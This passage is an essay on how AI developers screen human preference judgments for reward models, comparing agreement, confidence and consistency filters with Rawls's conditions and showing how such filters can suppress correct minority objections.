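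Knight answers a similar complaint from Joseph Raz, who said that reflective equilibrium amounts only to advice to be informed and consistent. Knight thinks Raz expects too much, because any method for choosing between moral views must rely on somebody's judgment, and the most we can ask for is a reasonable way of handling judgments. McPherson would rather begin by asking what moral thought is about and what we want from moral inquiry. He admits that these questions are difficult too. It is also hard to see how we could answer them without checking possible answers against judgments we already trust.

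The method also isn't quite as permissive as McPherson suggests. It would have required Calhoun to consider the arguments in the petitions that he urged the Senate not to receive, a modest requirement that he didn't meet.

McPherson seems right that reflective equilibrium can't tell us by itself whether to screen. Knowing the pass rates of particular screens can help us decide, and is useful whether or not we accept the method. But we can measure pass rates only for prejudices that somebody has already recognised.

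## Screening human feedback by agreement, confidence and consistency

Companies that train AI systems collect large numbers of human judgments and discard some before using the rest. They mostly ask annotators which of two AI answers is better. Many of these comparisons concern only style or accuracy, but some are moral, such as when one answer contains an insult or explains how to do something dangerous. Several of the companies' checks on these judgments resemble Rawls's conditions, and researchers have measured what some of the checks remove.

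### From choices to a reward model

Annotators can't judge every answer a system gives, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers annotators would choose. The reward model scores each answer, and developers then train the main system to produce answers that score highly.

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the probability that an annotator will choose A is

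1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ).

Suppose A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.0. The gap is 1.1, which gives A a 75% chance of being chosen. Each choice an annotator makes adds a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. The penalty is 0.29 if the annotator chooses A and 1.39 if the annotator chooses B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty. If annotators choose A in 75 of 100 such comparisons, the best gap is ln(75/25), or about 1.1. If they choose A in 90, the best gap is 2.2. If they always choose A, a larger gap always lowers the penalty, so the gap keeps growing until training stops.

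A gap of 1.1 can arise when everyone leans towards A and would choose it three times out of four, or when three-quarters of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that standard reward models fail to account for divisions between annotators. They also found that most disagreements in preference data came from sources such as unclear tasks and differing tastes in style, which challenges the usual assumption that disagreement is noise.

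### How much training still uses human choices

Developers can also get choices from AI systems. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses written principles to choose between answers, and its choices replace some of the human ones.

Recent documents show that human choices are still used in training, but not how much they contribute. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that crowd workers help to improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It says it also used data generated by other models, and aimed the later stages of training at the values in its written constitution. Its description of the training process does not give the share that came from people. OpenAI's public summary of the training content for GPT-6 Astra lists synthetic data and human-generated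 text. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI attributes part of that model's improved alignment to "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean grading by people, by models or by both.

Feedback from AI judges still needs screening. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes training data that relied on AI judges' ratings, which the researchers checked by comparing four judges. When they rebuilt the data from the other judges' ratings, 92% of the preferences kept their direction and only 1% reversed, so the choice of judge made little difference. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, just as neighbours may share a prejudice.

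### Rawls's conditions as operations on data

The table matches each condition to the nearest operation on human feedback data.

| Condition on a considered judgment | Operation on the data | What it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Test annotators before hiring them | Everything the rejected candidates would have said |
| Time and attention | Attention checks | Careless answers |
| Confidence | Ask how strongly annotators prefer an answer, and drop weak preferences | Close calls and hesitant objections |
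| Stability over time | Repeat items and compare the answers | Whims, guesses and changes of mind |
| Agreement | Take a majority vote, or drop items that divide annotators | Individual errors and minority views |
| Freedom from self-interest | Rules on pay and conflicts of interest | Answers that somebody paid for |

Calm has no obvious counterpart, since a company can't easily tell whether an annotator working at home is upset.

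The match is also poor for self-interest. An annotator seldom gains when one answer beats another. But in 1951 Rawls also wanted judges to face no reward or punishment for their verdicts, and annotators need to keep their jobs. If a company drops those who often disagree with the majority, they may lose money by objecting honestly. On some platforms, workers depend on an approval rating. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), for example, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues accepted only people with a rating of at least 98%. A worker who thinks unusual answers might lower their rating has a reason to avoid giving them. Anthropic's section on crowd workers covers fair pay and safe workplaces but doesn't mention conflicts of interest.

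### Testing the annotators

A developer can screen the judges themselves, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, which it released in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors by four criteria. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers by quality, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive requests, which the researchers graded out of 7. Finally, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it used this question to look for a varied team. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement and a grade of 6, but the final selection was subjective.

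For each request, the contractors then ranked four to nine answers, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons. Contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained with this feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

Unlike Rawls, who refused to define competent judges by their verdicts, OpenAI used two tests that selected people for agreeing with the researchers. Selecting for agreement is reasonable when checking whether someone can follow instructions or spot an obvious threat, but it is harder to defend when the question is whether a joke is offensive. Candidates who wanted the job also had a reason to guess what the researchers thought. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result was a model aligned to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers.

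OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without testing them. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, but members of the untested group agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the contractors who had passed the tests. The tests may still have worked, because people who are alert to what offends different groups might well disagree more often.

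### The harm that careless answers do

There are good reasons to screen out people who click at random. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced varying shares of a reward model's training labels with random ones. On RewardBench, a standard test where guessing scores about 0.5, the model scored 0.80 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.76 with half, 0.72 with three-quarters and 0.53 with all.

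A model could do so well with three-quarters of its labels random because random answers split evenly between A and B, so they shrink a majority without reversing it. If 75% of people choose A and we replace 30% of all the answers with coin tosses, A's share falls to 67.5%. The score gap falls from 1.1 to 0.73, but A still scores higher.

A smaller gap can still do harm, because developers use the scores to train the main system. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested two reward models by swapping labels at random. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap in one model, and swapping about 33% halved it in the other, but the usual measure of accuracy did not reveal the loss. When half of the labels were wrong, so that the choices contained no information, the scores increasingly followed the length of the answers, and a system trained on those scores might learn to write needlessly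 long answers.

This may help explain why earlier studies disagree about how much noise matters. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models tolerated some flipped labels without performing worse, though their predicted probabilities changed. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that language models trained with such feedback could be highly sensitive to noise, and that filtering the data was the most effective remedy.

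*Users as Annotators* (2025) describes keeping only the most attentive 80% of users. The best threshold depends on the users. Keeping more of them lets in careless answers, while keeping fewer may leave too little data to train on.

### Keeping only strong preferences

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether strong preferences last longer than weak ones. Participants compared two answers from an assistant and said whether one was much better, one was slightly better, or the two were about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the pairs again. They chose the same answer again in 74% of the comparisons where they had first called it much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" comparisons.

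The difference is in the direction Rawls would expect, but it comes from only 75 comparisons by ten people. If annotators with less common opinions feel less sure of them, as Koriat and Adiv's students did, a rule that keeps only strong preferences will also exclude those annotators more often than the people they disagree with.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) estimated the strength of preferences with reward models instead of asking annotators, and found that the weakest 20% of preferences made a reward model worse. Reversing those labels improved it, so deleting the data would have lost useful information. A model trained in the ordinary way on the strongest preferences quickly fitted them by picking up superficial patterns. It did better when the researchers softened the labels, so that training no longer treated each choice as completely certain.

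### Asking the same question again

Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. The analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in the other.

In one pair from the second study, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no elderly dependents and has waited three years. The patients also differ in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. The group split almost evenly, choosing A 53% of the time, but each participant gave their own more common answer 86% of the time on average. In the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, that average was at least 99%.

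Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. For the pair above, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. The researchers also used a Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave to each detail. In the disputed pairs, people changed their answers more often when the two patients had similar scores under these weights. A screen that removes unstable answers would remove many close calls and make these decisions seem easier than people find them.

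The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. In the second study, the predictions of two models of the same person matched on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. Models of an imaginary judge who always followed the same rules matched on only 89%, so part of the inconsistency came from the modelling. Still, a single session gives a fairly rough picture of what someone thinks. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) therefore proposes repeated questioning to try to capture deeply held views about kidney allocation instead of fleeting ones.

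A stability screen can also favour one side. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of human feedback data. One annotator rated the same exchange, in which a user said hello and the assistant offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

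In the data on harm, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Annotators' backgrounds and political views were weak predictors of inconsistency.

Part of this pattern may come from the scale. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary, and so will look consistent. The stricter verdicts therefore aren't necessarily more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether removing inconsistent annotators improves reward models. They also point out that consistency checks can't detect people who misunderstand a criterion in the same way every time. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may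 pass.

### Agreement depends on who is asked

An agreement screen needs several people's judgments of the same item, and much human feedback data doesn't include them. *ResponseRank* (2025) had four judgments of each comparison but kept one at random to imitate typical data collection. With only one judgment, a developer can't tell whether anyone would have disagreed.

Some developers who collect several judgments per item delete the items on which people disagree. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports removing 15% of samples because annotators could not reach a consensus. The annotators were a small group of PhD students, so the filter kept only what that group agreed on. The developers of the chat system described in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) had three people judge each pair of answers, then compared training on unanimous items with training on all the labels, including conflicting ones. The lower-agreement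 data worked well for predicting which answers people found engaging, though the developers thought that factual tasks might need stricter agreement.

A majority vote often hides why people disagree about offensive language. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts and answer questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate anti-Black posts as offensive (a correlation of −0.51) or racist (−0.57). The researchers used attention checks, so carelessness is a poor explanation. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, found weaker associations in the same direction.

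In the first study, 85% of participants were white and 13% were Black. If a developer took a majority vote among them, white participants would nearly always decide the result. However, the two groups' average ratings differed only slightly. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59. Beliefs mattered more than race in this study, so a racially mixed panel might still share a prejudice.

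Sap and colleagues also looked at Perspective API, a widely used program for detecting toxic language. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with ratings from people low in racist beliefs. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot study.

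Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that when a text may demean a group, that group's members are well placed to judge the harm. They are the most affected, and they probably have the most relevant experience. Rawls's ban on personal gain, read broadly, would exclude them because they are affected, as it excluded Frederick Douglass. But the paper's title goes a little further than its evidence, which shows that a targeted group can disagree with the majority. We need a moral argument to conclude that the majority is wrong.

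### How deletion removes correct objections

Suppose a developer is training an assistant to write wedding speeches and collects 1,000 comparisons. In each, one answer includes a joke whose premise is that deaf people are stupid, and the other is plainer. One annotator in ten is deaf. Every hearing annotator picks the answer with the joke, and every deaf annotator picks the plainer one. Suppose also that the deaf annotators are right that the joke should not be there. These numbers are invented, and real groups are less uniform.

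Three randomly chosen annotators judge each comparison. In 729 of 1,000 cases, all three are hearing (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729) and they unanimously prefer the joke. In one case all three are deaf. The other 270 cases have a mixed panel, so the annotators disagree.

If the developer deletes the comparisons that divided annotators, only three of the 300 objections remain. A hearing annotator's choice is kept if the other two panel members are also hearing, which happens 81% of the time, while a deaf annotator's choice is kept only 1% of the time. The remaining data look much cleaner because annotators agree on every item.

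The table compares deletion with other treatments. Down-weighting here means counting a comparison with a two-to-one split a third as much as a unanimous one. The last column gives the Bradley-Terry score gap that best fits the data if we treat all comparisons as alike.

| Treatment | Weight for the joke | Weight against it | Objections' share | Score gap in favour of the joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
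| Keep every label | 2,700 | 300 | 10% | 2.2 |
| Down-weight divided comparisons | 2,358 | 102 | 4.1% | 3.1 |
| Take the majority's choice in each comparison | 972 | 28 | 2.8% | 3.5 |
| Delete divided comparisons | 2,187 | 3 | 0.1% | 6.6 |
| Keep labels by group | 2,700 from hearing annotators | 300 from deaf annotators | 0% and 100% | Separate for each group |

Deletion triples the score gap compared with counting every label, because a choice must now win all three votes, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into 729 to 1. With panels of five, the gap would be five times as large. Down-weighting does less damage, but it still assumes that an objection deserves less weight because others on the panel disagreed with it.

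Some developers go further than deleting labels that a model classifies as wrong, and reverse them. *RLTHF* (2025) reports reversing 25% of the labels in one public dataset and 20% in another, after which systems trained on the data improved. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines two reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse. When people checked the results, they agreed with 86% of the labels kept and 92% of those reversed. This is good evidence that many of the original labels were mistakes. But a model trained mainly on choices made by hearing annotators would predict that people like the joke, and developers using it might turn the 300 objections into endorsements. A human check would catch this only if it included people who object to the joke.

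### Keeping labels by group

The agreement screen fails in this example because it only counts how many people dissent. It would treat a tenth of annotators who clicked the wrong answer by accident the same way. A developer can often tell these groups apart by repeating the question. Someone who clicks at random will repeat an earlier choice only about half the time, while a deaf annotator who objects to the joke will probably object again. Repeating the question can therefore protect a firm minority that a majority vote would overrule, though it won't help someone whose objection is hesitant.

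Developers also need to keep a record of who gave each label. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes a model that learns each annotator's labels separately. It matched or outperformed the baseline models on seven subjective tasks. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators by how often they agree with one another. This method predicted labels better than a majority vote or a separate model for each person, and it required fewer resources than the separate models. It could group the deaf annotators together without anyone asking who is deaf, if their choices differed from other people's often enough.

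Fleisig and colleagues built a system that identifies which group a text targets and predicts how members of that group would rate it. In their data, five people had rated each text's offensiveness from 0 to 4. The system's average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model that ignored who the raters were. But it identified exactly the right groups in only 58% of the texts the researchers checked, and was at least partly right in 81%. The researchers warn that predicting a group's opinions is no substitute for including its members, who may also disagree among themselves.

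Even with separate labels, the developer has to decide how to weigh them, because the assistant has to write one speech. If every annotator counts equally, the joke stays in. If the two groups count equally, they tie, and if the people mocked by the joke have the final say, the joke is cut. The developer can't determine from the data which rule is fair, but deleting the divided comparisons hides the fact that there was a decision to make.

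## Asking annotators for more considered judgments

Developers can also try to improve annotators' judgments before collecting them. The hearing annotators who preferred the wedding speech with the joke might have chosen differently if they had first imagined being a deaf guest, or heard from one. Researchers have tested or proposed several such methods, and most help meet at least one of the conditions that Rawls set in 1951.

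### Hiding people's own position

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant without knowing how it would affect them. This helps keep personal gain from biasing their judgments, since people can't favour themselves without knowing which choice would benefit them.

In the basic version, each participant belonged to a group of four who harvested trees for a bonus, on fields with different numbers of trees. An AI assistant would add to some members' harvests, and the participant decided whether it should help the players who started with the least or maximize the group's total harvest by helping those with the best fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while others found out only afterwards. The other three players were computer programs, though in most of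 the studies the researchers told participants that these players were people.

In four of the five studies, which recruited 2,508 people in total, participants behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off, with odds between 2.2 and 9.3 times those of people who knew their field. The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts of the results, and found no significant effect. So a veil might have little effect on annotators who compare two answers without any explanation of what is at stake.

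After the harvest, the researchers randomly assigned everyone a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. Some people would now lose out by repeating their choice. The table shows how many of those people in the second study repeated it anyway.

| First choice | Chose behind the veil | Chose knowing their field |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
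| Collect the most trees | 29% | 33% |

Weidinger and colleagues treat this as a test of Rawls's idea that people would still endorse their choice once the veil is lifted. The test is fairly undemanding because participants repeated a single choice within minutes and didn't have to answer any arguments. The veil made only one of the two choices more durable.

It is less clear why the veil works. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness explained about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk explained 6.5%. But participants gave their reasons after seeing the results, so some may have been justifying a choice they made for another reason. The veil also had an effect in the study where participants knew the other players were bots, so concern for other people can't be the whole explanation.

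A veil hides a person's position but doesn't change their beliefs. An annotator who thinks that deaf people enjoy jokes about deafness will keep the joke in the speech even if they might turn out to be deaf themselves. The organisers also decide which positions a participant might occupy. If a planter in 1850 had imagined that he might be any free citizen of Virginia, he would have had no reason to think about slavery from a slave's position.

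### Hearing other people first

For a fair hearing, Rawls required judges to listen to everyone concerned before deciding. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes an AI mediator that lets people respond to one another's views without meeting. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political or social question. The mediator drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse, the members criticise it, and the mediator writes a new version.

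The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after using the mediator, but not after members only read one another's opinions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay, notes that researchers have done relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation in general.

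A less divided group hasn't necessarily reached a better judgment. Tessler and colleagues trained the mediator to write statements that groups would approve of, which doesn't reward it for raising an objection that nobody in the group has made. If one person in ten is deaf, only 41% of randomly chosen groups of five will include a deaf person. In the other 59%, the members could agree on a statement that such jokes are harmless. The developer could put a deaf person in every group, but that person would have to persuade four others.

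In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman describe a method in which people compare values instead of political statements. Participants first describe the values they think should guide an AI's response in some situation. A language model then writes stories about fictional people who move from one value to another, and participants say whether each person became wiser. They count a value as wiser if it clarifies what really mattered in the old one, or balances it with something else important. When a majority agrees, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one, and these arrows form a "moral graph".

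This serves Rawls's requirement that a judge be willing to reconsider. About 70% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% gained respect for the other participants. These figures show that people found the process worthwhile, but not that the values at the end of the arrows were better. The researchers also prompted the model to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some people may have voted for a change only because its story was well told. Showing other participants a story about the opposite change would help measure this.

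The method could also strengthen a shared prejudice. Bishop Hopkins disliked slavery but concluded that the Bible permitted it. Many of his readers in 1861 would probably have said that he had become wiser, because he had weighed his feelings against the authority of Scripture. Enough votes like theirs would have pointed the arrow from a sound judgment to a mistaken one.

### Correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias

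In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. They propose an AI that predicts what the surgeon would decide if informed, rational and impartial. This would help meet several of Rawls's conditions, including careful inquiry into the facts. The surgeon would still make the decision, but would have a reason to stop and think if the AI disagreed.

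To build it, researchers would first ask the public and medical staff which features of a patient should affect who gets a kidney, and which should not. They would tidy the list and check it with new participants. Then they would ask people to choose between patients whose features conflict, for example when one has waited longer and the other would live longer. From these choices they would train a model of each person's judgments, and correct it for three kinds of error:

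- **Ignorance.** Researchers give participants different amounts of information and measure how their judgments change.
- **Confusion.** They vary how many features each patient has, perhaps three, six or nine. If someone gives a feature a lot of weight only when there are nine to consider, they may have been overwhelmed.
- **Bias.** They leave out features that participants themselves say should not count. In early surveys, the vast majority named race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth and reliance on government assistance.

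Race can still influence a model that leaves it out, because a postcode can reveal it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore suggest comparing the chances of black and white patients who are otherwise alike and correcting any difference. This requires somebody to record race, even though the model doesn't use it to choose. When Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg proposed these corrections, they had not tested all of them.

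Their method is attractive because it holds people to their own standards. They take the idea partly from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. But those standards may contain the prejudice. Most participants thought that smoking and drug and alcohol abuse should affect who gets a kidney. If part of that view is prejudice against addicts, the method keeps it, because few people would list it as a bias. Better information about addiction might change some minds, but most free Virginians in 1850 would have listed race among the features that ought to count.

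Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence* describes a related project by Jana Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong, and claims that computers can avoid "ignorance, confusion, and partiality". That seems too optimistic about partiality, since a model that learns from partial judgments will reproduce their partiality unless somebody notices it.

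An AI's prediction can also change the judgment it is supposed to check. In an experiment that Chan, Doyle and colleagues describe in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, participants answered 14 questions and then received an assessment of their moral outlook. They thought it came from an AI, but the researchers had assigned it at random. Participants told they would care more about life expectancy then favoured patients with a higher life expectancy. A tired surgeon might also defer to the AI instead of thinking again, so it would be safer to record the surgeon's own judgment first.

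### Reflective equilibrium for a model's principles

The methods so far concern people's judgments, but developers also write principles for their models. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that training a language model already resembles the search for a wide equilibrium. He compares the raw text a model learns from to a person's initial judgments, annotators' choices to considered judgments, the model's resulting behaviour to moral principles, and the written constitution and safety guidelines to background theories.

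The comparison makes annotators' choices seem more considered than they may be, because a quick decision between two answers need not meet any of Rawls's conditions. The constitution is also an odd background theory, because background theories are supposed to have independent support, for instance from psychology or economics. Brophy concedes that a constitution is only a set of instructions for the model. He also says that language models don't hold beliefs or endorse principles, so the designers have to do the reflecting.

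His practical proposal does not depend on the comparison. It has four phases:

1. Developers draft principles with help from experts, the public, and existing law and ethics.
2. People with different backgrounds judge how an AI should behave in particular scenarios, and developers check the principles against those judgments.
3. Developers examine both the principles and the judgments in the light of moral theories, law, social effects and research on bias.
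4. Where there is a conflict, they revise whichever part seems to be at fault.

In the last phase, which makes the biggest difference, Brophy wants developers to consider whether the constitution is wrong when a model's behaviour conflicts with it. Developers will usually want to correct the model instead. He also suggests measuring "filtration quality", which covers the diversity of the data, checks for bias, documentation, and how rigorously developers screened the initial judgments. He doesn't give a formula, so two developers could easily score the same data differently.

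Brophy also suggests scoring how well a model's judgments fit its principles and background theories. The score could help to find contradictions like Condorcet's, but a consistently prejudiced model would score well. Whether the four phases exposed a shared prejudice would depend mostly on whose judgments developers collected in the second phase. He recommends including marginalised communities.

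Anthropic uses the idea differently in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It hopes Claude will reach a kind of reflective equilibrium in which it endorses its core values after careful reflection. Anthropic acknowledges that training on the document shapes this endorsement, so it doesn't treat the endorsement as strong evidence that the values are right. Rawls had a similar reason for not choosing competent judges by the principles they already accepted.

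### Testing a screen against past prejudice

We can't easily check whether a screen catches prejudices that nobody has noticed yet, but we can test it on past prejudices that people have since recognised. Surviving documents cover only the questions their writers chose to address, but a language model trained on old text can produce a judgment on any case we like.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that showing a modern model examples of period prose did not make its output consistent with period style. It tentatively concludes that reliably simulating the past may require training a model on period text from the start.

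Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, took an intermediate approach. They further trained existing Llama 3 models on text from each of nine centuries, the thirteenth to the twenty-first, producing 18 models in two sizes. They wanted to develop training methods that follow or anticipate moral change, so that AI does not fix today's values in place. But Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, so the nineteenth-century version may have kept some modern values. Qiu and colleagues also report that their models had a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, and that the texts came from a narrow range of cultures.

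Other researchers have trained models only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a smaller model that also learned to follow instructions from historical documents. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) covers Classical Chinese up to 1840, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) covers Polish before 1918.

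These models can reproduce the prejudices of their period. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller Polish model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger version imitated a population study and invented figures that contradicted each other. The prompt was likely to produce this kind of writing, whereas a neutral opening about news from Warsaw led to a birth notice. Talkie completed a sentence about interracial marriage by calling it "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences are hostile to harmony.

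#### How the test would work

To test whether a stability screen would have removed the prejudice against interracial marriage, we could collect 1,000 judgments from talkie, using prompts that imitate different kinds of writer, and then ask each question again in different words. We would keep only the judgments that stayed the same, and compare the pass rate of judgments that condemned such marriages with that of judgments that accepted them. If the condemnations passed at least as often, the prejudice would be no less common among the judgments we kept.

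A second version would test a strong screen. We would present judgments on both sides, with reasons, to talkie and ask it which were justified. This would show how the screen might work when the examiner shares the assumptions of the time. The other conditions are harder to test because a model has no inheritance or job to lose, and how often it gives an answer need not match how confident people felt.

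*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) sets out four requirements for experiments in which people talk to historical models, and they apply here too. Researchers should document which texts the model was trained on, check the whole system for knowledge from after the model's period, settle the prompts in advance, and choose a suitable comparison. The second requirement matters for Talkie, which contains some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Its makers also used modern Claude models to train it for conversation, and admit that this makes its behaviour less true to the period. They built a modern model with the same design, which would make a good comparison.

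If a screen failed the test by keeping the condemnations and discarding the dissent, we would have a good reason not to rely on it against similar prejudices today. We would learn less if it passed, because we already know which answers we want to remove and could adjust the screen until it removed them. To reduce this problem, researchers could design a screen using judgments about married women's jobs and then test it on judgments about race. Even then, they would learn only how it handles prejudices that people later gave up.

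We also couldn't learn from the test how actual people would have fared. Yakura and colleagues point out that surviving texts over-represent people who could write, publish and have their work preserved. A model trained on books printed before 1860 would have learned much less from enslaved people than from their owners, so it might give a poor estimate of how often enslaved people would have passed.

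Talking to a historical model could still be useful if it made annotators question their own views. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 121 people talked to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5, and tried to predict the models' moral judgments. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who talked to talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66, while the GPT-5.5 group's rating barely moved. But the talkie group was not significantly more likely to report reconsidering their own values, though one of them wondered "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking".

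### A protocol for collecting judgments

The protocol below combines parts of these methods with checks that developers already use. None of the researchers above proposes it as a whole.

1. **Record the conditions of each judgment.** Alongside each choice, the developer stores how long it took, how sure the annotator felt, what information they had seen, and whether they had a stake in the question. Annotators also add a sentence giving their reason. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed twenty people about their reasons for kidney decisions to see whether simple models capture the important nuances. Written reasons could help with this on a larger scale.

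2. **Repeat some items.** Annotators judge about one item in ten again a week later, in a different order and with different wording. Boerstler and colleagues warn that unstable answers could leave an AI tool out of line with people's values, but that isn't a reason to delete them all. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, models of each individual predicted choices better than models built on stable preferences.

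3. **Seek out affected groups.** When an answer concerns a particular group, the developer adds annotators from that group. Everyone judges once alone, then reads a short statement from each side and judges again. The developer keeps both judgments, and shows no AI predictions before the first.

4. **Compare pass rates before applying a screen.** The developer works out how many judgments would survive in each group and on each side of the question. In the wedding example, suppose that a confidence screen would pass 80% of the 2,700 choices for the joke and 60% of the 300 against it. That leaves 2,160 and 180, so the objections' share would fall from 10% to 7.7%. The developer should find out why before using the screen.

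5. **Keep excluded judgments for review.** The developer sets them aside with the reason for their exclusion. A panel that includes people from affected groups regularly reads a sample and can restore any of them.

The third step would do the most to expose a prejudice that the original annotators share, because it brings in people who may not share it. It would not help if the affected group also shares the prejudice or cannot speak for itself.

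The protocol would cost more than ordinary data collection. Suppose a developer collects three judgments on each of 1,000 comparisons. Repeating a tenth of the 3,000 judgments adds 300, and assigning two extra annotators to each of 200 sensitive comparisons adds 400. Having all five annotators judge each sensitive comparison again after reading the statements adds another 1,000. Reviewing 300 excluded judgments brings the total to 5,000, two-thirds more than the original 3,000. Many of the extra judgments would also take longer, because annotators have to read statements and write reasons.

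Comparing groups requires enough people in each. If 60% of 100 deaf annotators pass a screen, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. With ten deaf annotators it is about 30 points, which is too wide to be very useful. Recruiting more means asking people to disclose a disability and then paying them to read jokes about it, and some will reasonably refuse. The developer would also need to store sensitive records of people's health, religion or race separately from the training data.

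The protocol also gives a lot of power to whoever runs it. They decide which groups count as affected, which facts annotators see, who writes the statements for each side, how large a gap in pass rates is acceptable, and who sits on the review panel. A company could treat a union member's judgment about automation as self-interested while admitting the judgments of its own staff, who may own shares. In 1850, a Virginia planter could have followed all five steps without listing enslaved people as an affected group.

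Developers could limit this power by publishing their rules before they collect data and the pass rates afterwards. They could also let outside researchers retrain the reward model with the excluded judgments restored, to see how much the screen changed the model. These researchers would still have only the judgments the developer chose to collect, so they should also have a say in which groups and questions are included.
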